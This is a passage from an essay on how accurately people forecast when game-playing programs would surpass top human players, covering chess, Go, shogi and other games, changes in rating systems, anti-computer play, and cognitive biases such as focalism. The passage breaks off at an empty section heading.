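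The second reason proved weak because AlphaGo learned from the moves of strong players and didn't need anyone to explain them. Levy attributed his error to not allowing for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to work on Go. His chess forecast had extrapolated from a method that already worked. He argued, largely correctly, that the known methods would not work for Go, but then assumed that nobody would find a better one for decades.

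He also seems to have kept the same date while the programs were improving. In 2006 programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. Tsan-sheng Hsu's *Games solved* (2013) puts the best programs at 1 to 4 kyu in 2008, 1 dan in 2010 and 3 dan in 2011 on the amateur scale, where dan grades rank above kyu grades. In March 2012 the program Zen beat a top-grade professional who gave it a four-stone handicap.

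Forecasters who used this trend came closer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. The same year, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. Both forecasts were about seven or eight years too late.

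In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that its Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October. The usual estimate seems to have been that such a win was ten years away. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), experts had thought it would be at least another ten years before a program could beat an elite professional. Google had an interest in making its success look surprising, but Toby Manning, who refereed the match, also told Scientific American that Go players had expected to wait another ten years or so. He had expected Fan Hui to win.

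After the announcement, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that a program would beat a professional during 2016 quickly rose from about 20% to about 90%. Even the earlier figure was more optimistic than the experts' forecast of ten years. If the chance was 20% in every year, there was an even chance of a win within about three years, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. An even chance within ten years would mean only about 7% a year.

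Predicting the match against Lee Sedol was harder. The day before it started, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning on Metaculus and 65% on a similar site, Good Judgment Open. *Human vs Machine*, by Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, reports that Fan Hui ranked only about 600th or 700th in the world and that experts thought a player like Lee would have beaten the October version comfortably. DeepMind said the program had become much stronger since then, but nobody else could test it. A forecast of 65% was therefore sensible, although we can't tell from one match whether it was better than 50% or 80%.

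### Havannah and shogi

Havannah is a game in which players place stones on a hexagonal board and try to form a ring or connect certain edges or corners. Its inventor, Christian Freeling, claimed in 2002 that no program would win one game out of ten against him within the next ten years, and offered €1,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong. In October 2012 he played ten games against three programs and won 7–3, but he lost the bet in the second game, to a program called Lajkonik. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Havannah*, Lajkonik had played badly in the first game with automatically chosen settings, and its programmer then replaced them with settings based largely on his own intuition.

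MindSports, Freeling's website, describes the match as a 7–3 win for humanity but acknowledges that the programs met the challenge. Freeling had set himself a very hard task, since even a 50% chance of winning ten games in a row requires about a 93% chance of winning each one. By the Elo formula, that means a lead of nearly 460 rating points, whereas we'd expect a 7–3 score from a lead of about 150. Programs won single games sooner than Freeling had forecast, but the best people were still ahead. A program first won four games in a row against a top-ranked player in 2019, on a smaller board.

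Yoshiharu Habu, the top shogi player, predicted in 1996 that a computer would beat him in 2015. He was about right, since programs began beating active professionals in public matches in 2013, and by 2017 the strongest programs were better than the strongest people.

Two later forecasts, both about shogi, were less accurate. In 2001 the researchers Iida, Sakuta and Rollason thought shogi programs of world-championship strength were still a few decades off. Akira Watanabe, who held one of the game's main titles, beat the program Bonanza in 2007 but said afterwards that he could have lost. The next year he thought he could beat shogi programs for another ten years, which was slightly too optimistic.

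### How long programs took to pass human players

A forecaster can also look at how long programs took to cross the human range in other games. AI Impacts has estimated this for chess, Go and StarCraft, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses a similar method for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

| Game | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
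| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit hold 'em | Above average, 1997 | Superhuman, 2015 | 18 |

The starting dates are rough. The chess date comes from a chart that gives no sources, and the StarCraft date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The last two rows cover less than the full range, because AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best StarCraft players and the poker figure starts from above-average play.

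The date when computers overtook the best Go players is more certain. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 didn't by itself prove that it was stronger than him, but a new version that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. The October version was stronger than Ke unless the May version was at least that much weaker than him, which is hard to believe because it had just beaten him.

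Anyone with these figures would have rejected Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast, because chess programs were only just reaching beginner level when the pair made it, and none of the four games went from beginner level to the top in ten years. But the same figures could mislead someone about Go, since adding chess's 49 years to 1987 gives 2036, almost exactly Levy's date. The Wikipedia editor who gave Arimaa programs another 50 years reasoned in much the same way.

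### Which way did forecasters miss?

The table scores each forecast against the event it named, or against the crossover if it spoke only of champion-level play.

| Made | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion by 1967 | First match win over the champion in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| 1968 | Levy: no computer beats him in a chess match by 1978 | He lost to Deep Thought in 1989 | Right |
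| 1984 | Levy: a program beats a chess grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994 | Late 1980s | Right |
| 1984 | Levy: a program plays bridge like a strong club player by 1994 | First notable result in 1998 | Probably too early |
| 1984 | Levy: no Go program above beginner level by 1994 | Programs passed beginners by 1987 | Too late |
| 1986 | Levy: a program wins a match against the chess champion in 1997 | 1997 | Right, by his later account |
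| By 1994 | Levy: no Go program wins a match against a professional by 1994 | 2015 | Right |
| Mid-1990s on | Levy: champion-level Go in about 2035 | 2017 | 18 years too late |
| 1996 | Habu: a computer beats him at shogi in 2015 | Programs were ahead by 2017 | About right |
| 1997 | Seirawan: Kasparov easily beats Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Too late |
| 1997 | Hut: perhaps 100 years until computers win at Go | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
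| 2001 | Müller: many decades until champion-level Go | 2017 | Too late |
| 2001 | Iida and colleagues: a few decades until champion-level shogi | By 2017 | Too late |
| 2002 | Freeling: no program wins one Havannah game in ten by 2012 | Programs won three in 2012 | Too late |
| 2008 | Watanabe: he can beat shogi programs for ten more years | Programs were ahead by 2017 | Slightly too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom and Coulom: about ten years until a program beats the best at Go | 2016 | About 8 years too late |
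| 2016 | Good Judgment Open and Metaculus: AlphaGo has about a 65% chance against Lee | AlphaGo won | On the right side |

Both forecasts in the table that predicted too early a date were made before 1990, and nearly all those that predicted too late a date were made in the mid-1990s or afterwards. Sonas's doubts about chess programs in 2003 fit this pattern, but Fotland's hope of a quick win at Arimaa in the same year doesn't. It is also hard to separate the effect of the period from that of the game, since most of the older forecasts were about chess and most of the later ones were about Go and shogi.

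Forecasts may also depend on whether the forecaster builds programs or plays the game. Simon, Newell and Fotland were all building programs, and they expected computers to win sooner than they did. Players such as Seirawan, Watanabe and Freeling expected people to keep winning for longer than they did. The pattern isn't reliable, though. Habu was a player and got the date about right, while Müller and Coulom wrote Go programs and predicted too late a date. Levy, who played chess at a high level and ran a company that wrote game programs, made errors in both directions.

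The state of the programming methods seems to explain more. When Levy made his estimate for chess, programs had been improving for years through faster searching, the approach that eventually beat Kasparov. When Simon and Newell made their forecast, and when Hut made his, no program was close to good enough, so they had to guess how long it would take to find better methods or build much faster machines. Both forecasts were wrong by a factor of about five. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for something that took almost fifty, and Hut allowed a hundred for something that took about twenty.

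Later forecasts about Go weren't much better when measured the same way. Bostrom and Coulom missed by far fewer years than Hut, but they allowed ten years for something that took about two. They could extrapolate from the progress made with Monte Carlo tree search, but DeepMind's new method then brought faster progress than that trend suggested.

### Which forecasts do people remember?

We can't treat the table as a fair sample, since many of these forecasts are remembered only because later events made them interesting. A journalist went back to Hut in 2016 because his hundred-year forecast had turned out so badly. Simon and Newell's forecast is famous for the same reason. Four decades later, Simon (1998) was still answering an enquiry about it, and urged the enquirer to read the whole article to understand the predictions and the reasons for them.

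Forecasters also choose which of their predictions to retell. Levy wrote in 2016 that most of his public forecasts had been "spot on", and listed his successes in chess and one failure, in Go. He left out his 1984 forecasts about bridge and about Go programs staying at beginner level. Some forecasts are never settled. In 1990 the bridge champion Zia Mahmood offered £1,000,000 for a program that could beat him. He withdrew the offer after a program did well against him in 1998.

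Forecasts that computers would win later than they did may also get more attention than forecasts that they would win sooner. When computers win sooner than expected, there is often a famous match, and reporters look for people who said it couldn't happen. When a predicted win doesn't come on time, there is usually nothing to report. In the late 1970s, for example, a team at Duke University thought its checkers program might be one of the ten best players in the world. The champion, Marion Tinsley, dismissed the idea, and as late as 1992 he beat a much stronger program in a match. Few people outside checkers remember the Duke team's claim. If such claims were common, a list of famous forecasts will overstate how often people predicted computer wins too late.

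People can misremember forecasts even when a record exists. Years after AlphaGo's match against Lee, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance. Others looked up the recorded figures, which were 64% and 65%. Yudkowsky replied that those figures covered everyone on the forecasting sites, while he meant only superforecasters, so he may still have remembered correctly. But more than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus had given AlphaGo a better chance than 20%.

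Forecasts that cover a whole list of games are useful because nobody could pick out only the interesting predictions later. In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg predicted how well programs would play each of about fifteen games in 2000. In 2000 van den Herik and two other colleagues made a similar list for 2010. Hsu reproduces both lists.

The 1990 list did well. It correctly predicted that by 2000 programs would be clearly better than the best people at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, about equal to them at chess, and still amateurs at Go on the full board. Its prediction that programs would also be clearly ahead at backgammon was probably a little too early, since the world champion narrowly won a 100-game match in 1998. It predicted that by 2000 researchers would solve the African game awari, meaning work out the result of perfect play, but they did so in 2002. It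 slightly underestimated progress in renju, a five-in-a-row game. It predicted only that programs would surpass the best players by 2000, but researchers solved the game that year.

The second list was right that by 2010 chess programs would be clearly better than any human, researchers would have solved checkers, and full-board Go programs would still be amateurs. Its prediction that researchers would also have solved Othello by then was too early.

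These lists have none of the huge errors found in the famous forecasts, and the few clear misses overestimated computers slightly more often than they underestimated them. The forecasters knew the programs well and were predicting only ten years ahead, mostly for games where the methods were already working. They could correctly say that Go programs would still play at an amateur level in 2010 without having to judge whether the programs would catch up with human experts in 2016 or in 2096.

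## Do human experts keep improving, and can it be measured?

Human experts keep improving, but usually much more slowly than programs. The record human chess rating rose by about two points a year between 1972 and 2014, whereas programs gained about 30 points a year in their games against people before overtaking them. Such slow human progress hardly changes when programs overtake people. But people can improve much faster for a few years when a game is new or when they are working out how to beat a particular program.

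### Why ratings can miss it

A chess player's rating changes after each game as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

In the Elo rating formula, K sets how much a single game can change a player's rating. The two players' actual scores add up to one, and so do their expected scores, so if K is the same for both, one player gains exactly as many rating points as the other loses. Games then only move points between players, so progress that everyone shares doesn't show up in the ratings.

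Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, reports that FIDE's first list had 555 players and its July 2026 list about 560,000. FIDE has lowered the minimum rating for the list, and in 1987 it gave almost all the women 100 extra points. Ratings can drift very far when a group of players compete only among themselves. In 1997 Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner who had organised many events for a few weak fellow prisoners, appeared second on the United States list with a rating of 2789. A writer who looked at his games thought his true strength was 2300 at best.

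A champion's rating that stays flat for ten years therefore doesn't prove that champions have stopped improving. To find out, we need to compare them with something outside the rating pool, as Arimaa players could briefly do with the program Bomb.

### The deadlock of 2003

Sonas, who took hidden improvement seriously, began his series in October 2003, a few weeks before Kasparov was due to play the program X3D Fritz. That July, the best program on the Swedish computer chess list had passed 2800, a rating only two humans, Kasparov and Kramnik, had ever reached. Sonas assumed that most of his readers expected a computer to be undeniably stronger than the top players within months. But the Swedish ratings came mainly from games between computers, so he looked at how programs had done against people.

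In the 742 games, programs had a performance rating (the rating that fits their scores) of 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000. It rose only 62 points more in 2001–2003, and that gain came from beating players rated below 2550. According to the second article on ChessBase, programs had entered seven events in a row against such players and finished each with at least four more wins than losses, which had almost never happened before mid-2001.

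Players ranked 21st to 200th in the world were still scoring 35% to 40% against computers, as they had a few years earlier. By the Elo formula, that puts the programs 70 to 110 points above them, or roughly level with the top 20, who had just drawn seven matches in a row against computers. Sonas concluded that the best humans were somehow improving as fast as the machines. He wrote that it was "NOT inevitable that computers will surpass humans", and that the deadlock might well last another ten years.

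In October 2004, in Bilbao, a special-purpose machine called Hydra and the program Fritz, running on a laptop, each scored 3½ out of 4 against leading grandmasters. The following June, Hydra beat Michael Adams, who ranked seventh in the world, by 5½–½. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) attributes the machines' success partly to better programs and partly to weaker human competition, since Kasparov had just retired and no remaining player was as good.

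AI Impacts used the Swedish rating list to conclude that the top chess program's rating passed the top human's in 2006. Sonas had good reason to distrust that list. If its ratings were still 100 points too high, the program Rybka's rating would have been about 2800 instead of 2902, which is below Kasparov's record. But match results from 2005 and 2006 suggest about the same date.

Sonas allowed for human progress and still expected the crossover later than it came, partly because he had so few games to analyze. If programs had been gaining 30 rating points a year on the players just below the top 20, the programs' score against those players would have risen from about 62% to about 74% in three years. With 50 games in each period, chance would hide a rise of that size more often than not.

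### Counting human progress twice

Sonas's figure of 30 points a year is easy to misuse. A program's performance rating depends on its opponents' ratings and on how far it is ahead of them or behind them in real strength:

performance rating = opponents' rating + (program's strength − opponents' strength)

Suppose programs' skill grows by 50 points a year and every human's by 20, but the humans' ratings stay the same because they improve together. The programs' performance rating then rises by 30 points a year. That figure already accounts for human improvement, so a 300-point gap will close in ten years. A forecaster who subtracts another 20 points for human improvement will calculate that the gap shrinks by only 10 points a year and will take 30 years to close.

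If human ratings do rise as players improve, the gap still closes by 30 points a year, because the program's performance rating rises by 50 and the top players' ratings by 20. It is therefore safe to subtract any rise in the best players' published ratings from the program's, but not to subtract more for progress that the ratings don't show.

Ratings from games between computers need the opposite correction, because human progress has not been subtracted from them. They also exaggerate how much programs improve against people, which is probably a larger fault. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, estimated that faster hardware was adding about 40 points a year on the Swedish list and better software about 30. Against people, programs had gained only 30 in total. He thought looking 17 moves ahead instead of 15 helped a program greatly against a computer that looked 15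 ahead, but less against a person who never looked nearly that far. Programmers could also buy older programs and look for weaknesses in their opening play.

The Swedish association set the level of its list from 337 tournament games that computers played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. By 2000 the best programs were doing worse against people than the list implied, so the association took 100 points off every rating. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said possible causes included a "human learning effect", differences between Swedish and international ratings, and a tendency for ratings to spread out when computers play only each other. If learning was the whole explanation, people gained about 100 points against computers in roughly nine years, or about 11 points a year.

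### Judging the moves

A modern chess engine can measure players from any period against the same standard. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to rate players by the quality of their moves, without considering who won. The engine assigns a value to nearly every legal move in a position. A statistical model then estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move, with stronger players more likely to choose better ones. Regan fitted the model to thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700, so he could find the rating that best matched anyone's moves. He excluded the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead, because people make larger errors in lopsided games.

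By this measure, a rating of 2700 reflected about the same standard of play in the 2000s as in the 1970s. Regan and Haworth thought that, if anything, ratings for a given standard of play had fallen slightly. Regan, Macieja and Haworth reached the same conclusion in *Understanding distributions of chess performances* by comparing the average errors in tournaments of equal strength over the years. The rise in ratings at the top therefore reflected better play. Marginal Revolution's *Are chess players getting better over time?* (2011) quotes Regan and Haworth's example that only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, while there were usually thirty or more such players in the 2000s.

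The top chess rating has risen much less than the number of strong players. Fischer peaked at 2785 in 1972, Kasparov at 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen at 2882 in 2014, a rise of 97 points in 42 years. Carlsen's record still stood in July 2026. According to Howard, the average ratings of the top ten and top fifty have also levelled off.

A much larger study, *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), also found slow, steady gains. It covered the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65, and compared 11.6 million of their and their opponents' moves with the choices of the engine Stockfish 16. The analysis left out the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60. The best players became more accurate over the whole period. Only the juniors improved sharply at one point, in the late 1990s, when strong programs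 and game databases became easy to get. The newer engines that use neural networks had made no significant difference to the top players by 2021.

The top 20 players chose the engine's first choice more often in years when computers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that computers caused the improvement, because any two things that rise steadily over the same 37 years will correlate. Players who train with engines may also learn to pick the engine's choice among equally good moves. That would raise the match rate without making anyone stronger, though it should have little effect on the average size of players' errors.

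It also matters whose progress a researcher measures. Funes ran a website where people played Tron, a game of steering a moving trail around an arena without crashing, against computer opponents. *Human Behavior* reports that the 78 people who played at least 400 games rose on average from −2.4 to −0.8 on his scale of strength. Treated as a single player, however, the humans did not improve, because beginners kept arriving. People who weren't improving may have been more likely to quit before 400 games, so the average gain among the 78 probably overstates how fast a typical player learns. Neither measure is much use for forecasting when computers will overtake human experts, because that depends on the best players. Bilalić and colleagues came closer to measuring the best human performance by choosing a new top 20 each year.

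These results make it hard to accept Sonas's explanation of the deadlock, if it means grandmasters were getting better at chess as fast as programs were. Kasparov's rating peaked in 1999, near the start of the deadlock, and a given rating still represented the same level of skill. Either programs had temporarily stopped gaining on strong players, or the deadlock was partly luck, or the players were learning something that helped them only against computers.

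Regan's ratings offer a hint about which it was. He applied his method to the moves in three of the drawn matches:

| Match | Score | Program's moves | Human's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz v Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior v Kasparov, 2003 | 3–3 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| X3D Fritz v Kasparov, 2003 | 2–2 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |

The program's moves scored better in every match, although only in the last was the difference larger than the combined margin of error. The method may favour programs, since Regan admits that it really measures similarity to Rybka. But the figures fit the idea that the programs were already choosing better moves overall, and that Kramnik and Kasparov held them by steering for positions where that advantage mattered less.

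### Anti-computer play and the novelty advantage

Players call this anti-computer play. A chess program of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and was strongest in open positions with many captures and threats. The usual advice was to block the position with pawns, so that there was little to calculate, and to build an advantage too slowly for the program's search to detect.

It was hard to carry out. In 2005 Rustam Kasimdzhanov got such a position against a free version of Fritz, and a grandmaster in the audience said it would have given him an 80% chance of winning against a human. But to win he had to open the position at some point, and he seems to have done it too early. With less than three minutes left against the computer's 35, he settled for a draw.

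Some of the advice was also doubtful. In *How (not) to play chess against computers*, Sonas (2003) checked the previous five years' games and found that computers had done badly in the Sicilian and King's Indian defences, which players thought of as sharp openings that suited computers. He found a clearer pattern in sacrifices. Yasser Seirawan, Joel Benjamin and John van der Wiel, who seldom won by giving up material, did better against computers than their ratings implied. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov won that way at least twice as often, and they played at least 200 rating points below their usual strength against computers. People also did worse as a match against a computer went on, probably because they got tired.

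So some top players could gain a lot just by dropping bad habits, without becoming better at chess. But they could make that gain only once, while programmers could keep improving their programs. By 2005 programmers were learning how to keep positions open, and the makers of Fritz had spent about 18 months teaching it to play sensibly when there were no immediate threats.

A program is hardest to beat before people have had time to study it, so its first match is a poor guide to later ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the world champions but soon afterwards lost ten games in a row to one team. OpenAI then retired the program, so nobody learned whether the best teams could also have beaten it repeatedly, or whether more training would have fixed the weakness.

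The Go program KataGo has been tested for much longer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version searching deeply enough to be stronger than any human. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo didn't detect until too late. The attacker otherwise played badly and lost to amateurs. But people could understand the trick, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

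KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such games, which made the attack harder but didn't get rid of it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move.

Because of results like this, a single rating can mislead. KataGo beats the best professionals in ordinary play, the professionals would easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. An Elo scale can't represent that cycle. A second program, rather than human players, found KataGo's weakness by playing huge numbers of games against an unchanging copy of it, so this result alone doesn't justify moving the date of the Go crossover. If match conditions let people prepare that way, the crossover would be open to dispute.

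### Experts who learn from machines

Programs also help experts improve. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study of the 1980s in which West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly couldn't. The early machines were too weak to teach the very best players much.

In Go, strong programs became freely available in 2017, soon after they had overtaken people. The quality of professionals' moves had stayed about the same for years. Within two years it rose by about two percentage points and then levelled off, according to work by Choi and colleagues that Bilalić and colleagues summarise. Korean players doing military service, and so without access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the improvement.

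Shin and colleagues (2023) studied professional games from 1950 to 2021 and found that moves had become both better and more original since AlphaGo. They scored each move as

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the engine's move − chance after the player's move)

with the chances in per cent. A player who chooses a move with a 52% chance when the engine's choice has 55% scores 97.

Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves, because an earlier study had found no improvement after that. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues that professionals had simply memorised the openings that engines usually play. Shin and colleagues had tested for this and found that moves were still better after a game had left all known positions. The blogger answers that Go players memorise patterns for one corner at a time, so a new whole-board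 position can consist entirely of familiar parts. In one of the blogger's own games, the position was new from move 7, but both players were still playing from memory at move 36.

This is a good objection to the test, but a memorised improvement still counts in a contest with a machine. The improvement has limited value, though, because the first 60 moves rarely decide a game, which usually lasts about 240.

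Other evidence suggests that Go players have changed their style more than their strength. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as an engine. But *Matilda* (2026) found that adding an engine's search to a model of human play improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals now leave more fights unsettled at once, as engines do. That trend began around 2008, though, and beginners leave even more fights unsettled, so the number of unsettled fights isn't a measure of skill.

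*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can keep using a machine's idea after the machine is gone. In the experiment, 1,155 people solved puzzles in which the best strategy was to accept losses early to reach large rewards later. The participants formed 30 groups of five generations, and each later generation could watch high scorers from the one before. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs.

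Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy. In the groups that mixed people and programs, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a program, though nobody told them which players were programs. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 groups. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people keep a machine's discovery if it is hard for people to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better.

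The timing of such learning matters for forecasts because the best experts can learn most from a program once it plays better than they do, and by then the crossover has usually passed. The gap may also be far too large to close. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives 3,900 as a rating that no human Go player has exceeded, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games between programs, so it may be inflated, but if it is accurate, the best human could expect to score less than one point in 1,000 games against it.

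People who use engines during the game can stay ahead of engines for longer than unaided players can. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) rated the moves of human-computer teams in 2007–08 tournaments at 3106, compared with 2985 for the best engines playing alone. By 2013 engines alone had reached 3083, and the teams' advantage had almost disappeared.

### How much human progress would move the date?

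If human experts steadily gain a third as many points a year as the program, the crossover formula gives a wait 50% longer than if they didn't improve at all. Chess programs gained about 30 points a year against people, so the best players would have had to gain 10 a year to lengthen the wait that much. They gained about two a year, which turns a ten-year wait into one of ten years and eight or nine months.

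A single burst of learning can matter more. It delays the crossover by the points gained divided by the rate at which the gap is closing. If learning to play against computers was worth the full 100 points that the Swedish association took off its list, it delayed the crossover by three or four years. The five-year deadlock that Sonas described would have required a gain of about 140 points, which is not much more. He was probably right that people had found a way to keep up, but they could not keep improving that way indefinitely.

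Human progress was decisive in Arimaa in 2003, when the game was new and the best players improved even faster than the program Bomb. By contrast, in Go, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo it revealed in October 2017 at 327 points above the one that had beaten Ke Jie in May. At the rate chess champions have improved, people would need about 140 years to gain as much.

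## Why do people notice the machine's progress more than the human's?

We know of no experiment showing that people notice a machine's progress more than a human's. This explanation for why people expect computers to overtake experts too soon is an inference from related findings. When people judge a contest, they think mostly about one of the competitors, and they often underestimate how much they will learn. But these habits can make forecasts too late as well as too early. In the few experiments that asked about learning by people and by machines, most participants thought people were better at learning.

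### Attention to one competitor

If something helps everyone in a contest equally, the competitors' average chance of winning stays the same. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003, *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People’s Optimism in Competitions*) showed in six experiments that people become more optimistic anyway. Extra years before a match similarly give both programs and experts time to improve, though perhaps not equally. A forecaster who considers only how the programs will improve will expect them to catch up too soon.

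In one experiment, 89 students rated how various events in a course would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of the class. Seventy thought an exam written for graduate students would hurt their chances and two thought it would help, though everyone else would take the same exam. When the instructor added ten points to everyone's score, 45 thought this would help them and 42 saw that it would make no difference.

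Other students estimated their chances of winning each topic in a trivia game between two people. Half of the 30 topics were easy, such as fast food chains, and half were hard, such as the history of Mesopotamia. Every topic would have one winner, so the estimates should have averaged 50% for both easy and hard topics.

| What students estimated | Easy topics | Hard topics |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance against someone they had just met | 63% | 19% |
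| Own chance, in a repeat of the experiment | 55% | 25% |
| Opponent's chance, in the same repeat | 48% | 57% |
| Own chance against an imagined stranger | 62% | 31% |
| Own chance against an imagined friend | 56% | 45% |

The students knew that their opponents would find the hard topics hard too. In the repeat, 160 participants rated their opponents' knowledge at 5.0 out of 7 on easy topics and 2.5 on hard ones, close to the ratings they gave themselves. But they made little use of this when they estimated who would win. A forecaster could likewise agree that experts keep improving, but leave that out when estimating when computers will overtake them.

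Windschitl and colleagues identified two causes, egocentrism (the tendency to think about oneself more than about others) and focalism (the tendency to think about whichever competitor the question names). Both seem to have played a part. In the third row of the table, students asked about their opponent rated the opponent's chance 9 points lower on easy topics than on hard ones. With focalism alone, they would have thought mostly about the opponent and rated the opponent's chance higher on easy topics. Egocentrism alone would have lowered it by about 30 points, mirroring the increase in the students' own chance.

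Someone watching a contest between programs and experts is on neither side, so only focalism applies. Windschitl and colleagues describe an experiment by Don Moore and Tai Kim that comes closest to this case. Participants took a quiz that was either simple or very difficult. Some then bet that they had beaten a randomly selected person, while others bet that one randomly selected person had beaten another. Both groups bet more after the simple quiz, even though its simplicity gave neither stranger an advantage.

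A forecaster asked "When will computers beat the experts?" may think mainly about programs, because the question is about computers. The predicted date will be too early if the forecaster thinks of things that help programs, such as faster hardware. It can be too late if the forecaster thinks of obstacles that also affect people, such as the number of possible moves in Go, and counts them only against programs. Levy gave the number of moves as one of his reasons for expecting champion-level Go programs only in about 2035.

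People building game programs tended to predict computer wins too early, and players tended to predict them too late, though there were exceptions. Egocentrism fits this pattern. Radzevick and Moore (2008), in *Myopic biases in competitions*, found that people are more confident when their own side is strong, however strong the other side is, partly because they look mainly for information about their own side. A programmer knows which of the program's faults will be fixed next, while a player knows which of its weaknesses can still be exploited.

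### How large is the effect?

The effect was much smaller when the students knew their opponent well. Their estimates for easy and hard topics differed by 32 percentage points against an imagined stranger and by 11 against a friend. Forecasters who know the top players well may therefore be less likely to forget about those players' progress.

It also affects what people do. In a poker experiment with 97 students, some rounds had wild cards, which can stand for any other card. The wild cards were equally likely to help every player, but the students bet 23% to 29% more chips in those rounds. They bet more even before they looked at their cards.

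Part of the effect seems to come from vague questions. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, gave 139 students an easy or a difficult quiz, then asked how they had done compared with others. The quiz's difficulty explained 29% of the variation in their answers on a scale from "well below average" to "well above average", 14% when they estimated what percentage of the group they had beaten, and 10% when they bet real money. In three more experiments, participants compared other people whose scores they could see, and the effect appeared on vague scales but not when the question had a definite answer.

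A crossover date is a definite answer, so a forecaster with reliable figures for both the machine and the human experts might make little or no error of this kind. But the human figures are usually missing. The trivia players also gave definite answers, as percentages, and still made large errors when they had to guess how much their opponents knew.

Missing information can produce the same pattern even in someone who reasons well. Suppose you score 90% on an unfamiliar quiz and would have guessed beforehand that most people score 50%. Your score suggests that the quiz is easy but doesn't prove it, so you might raise your estimate for everyone else to only 75%. You now believe that you are above average, without having made a mistake in your reasoning. Moore and Small (2007) use this explanation for why people rate themselves above others at easy tasks and below them at hard ones.

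A spectator who has seen ten years of computer results but nothing about human progress is in a similar position. The sensible assumption is that experts improve at about the usual speed for an established game. It would have worked well for chess but badly for Arimaa in 2003, when the game was new.

### Forgetting how good the rivals will be

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found a related mistake in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), an experiment about starting a business. In each round, the players decided separately whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant who ranked too low lost $10. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on a test of skill in others.

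More players entered when they were betting on their own skill. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants together made an average of $16.87 in rounds that depended on chance and lost $1.56 in those that depended on skill. Each surplus entrant cost the group $10, so the difference means that nearly two more players entered per round when skill mattered.

Some players had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings, and they entered too often by an even wider margin. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". As Collins explains in *Overconfidence*, these players seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

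Forecasts about games have a similar problem, because the best human players when a program overtakes them may not be the best players today. A forecaster who compares a program with today's champion has to allow for newcomers, and a new game that is becoming popular will attract more of them.

This mistake can also lead people to expect too little of themselves. Collins describes a later experiment in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. Fotland took up Arimaa because he thought its players were still weak. A programmer who stayed away because the game looked hopeless might have been wrong for the same reason.

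### Underrating future learning

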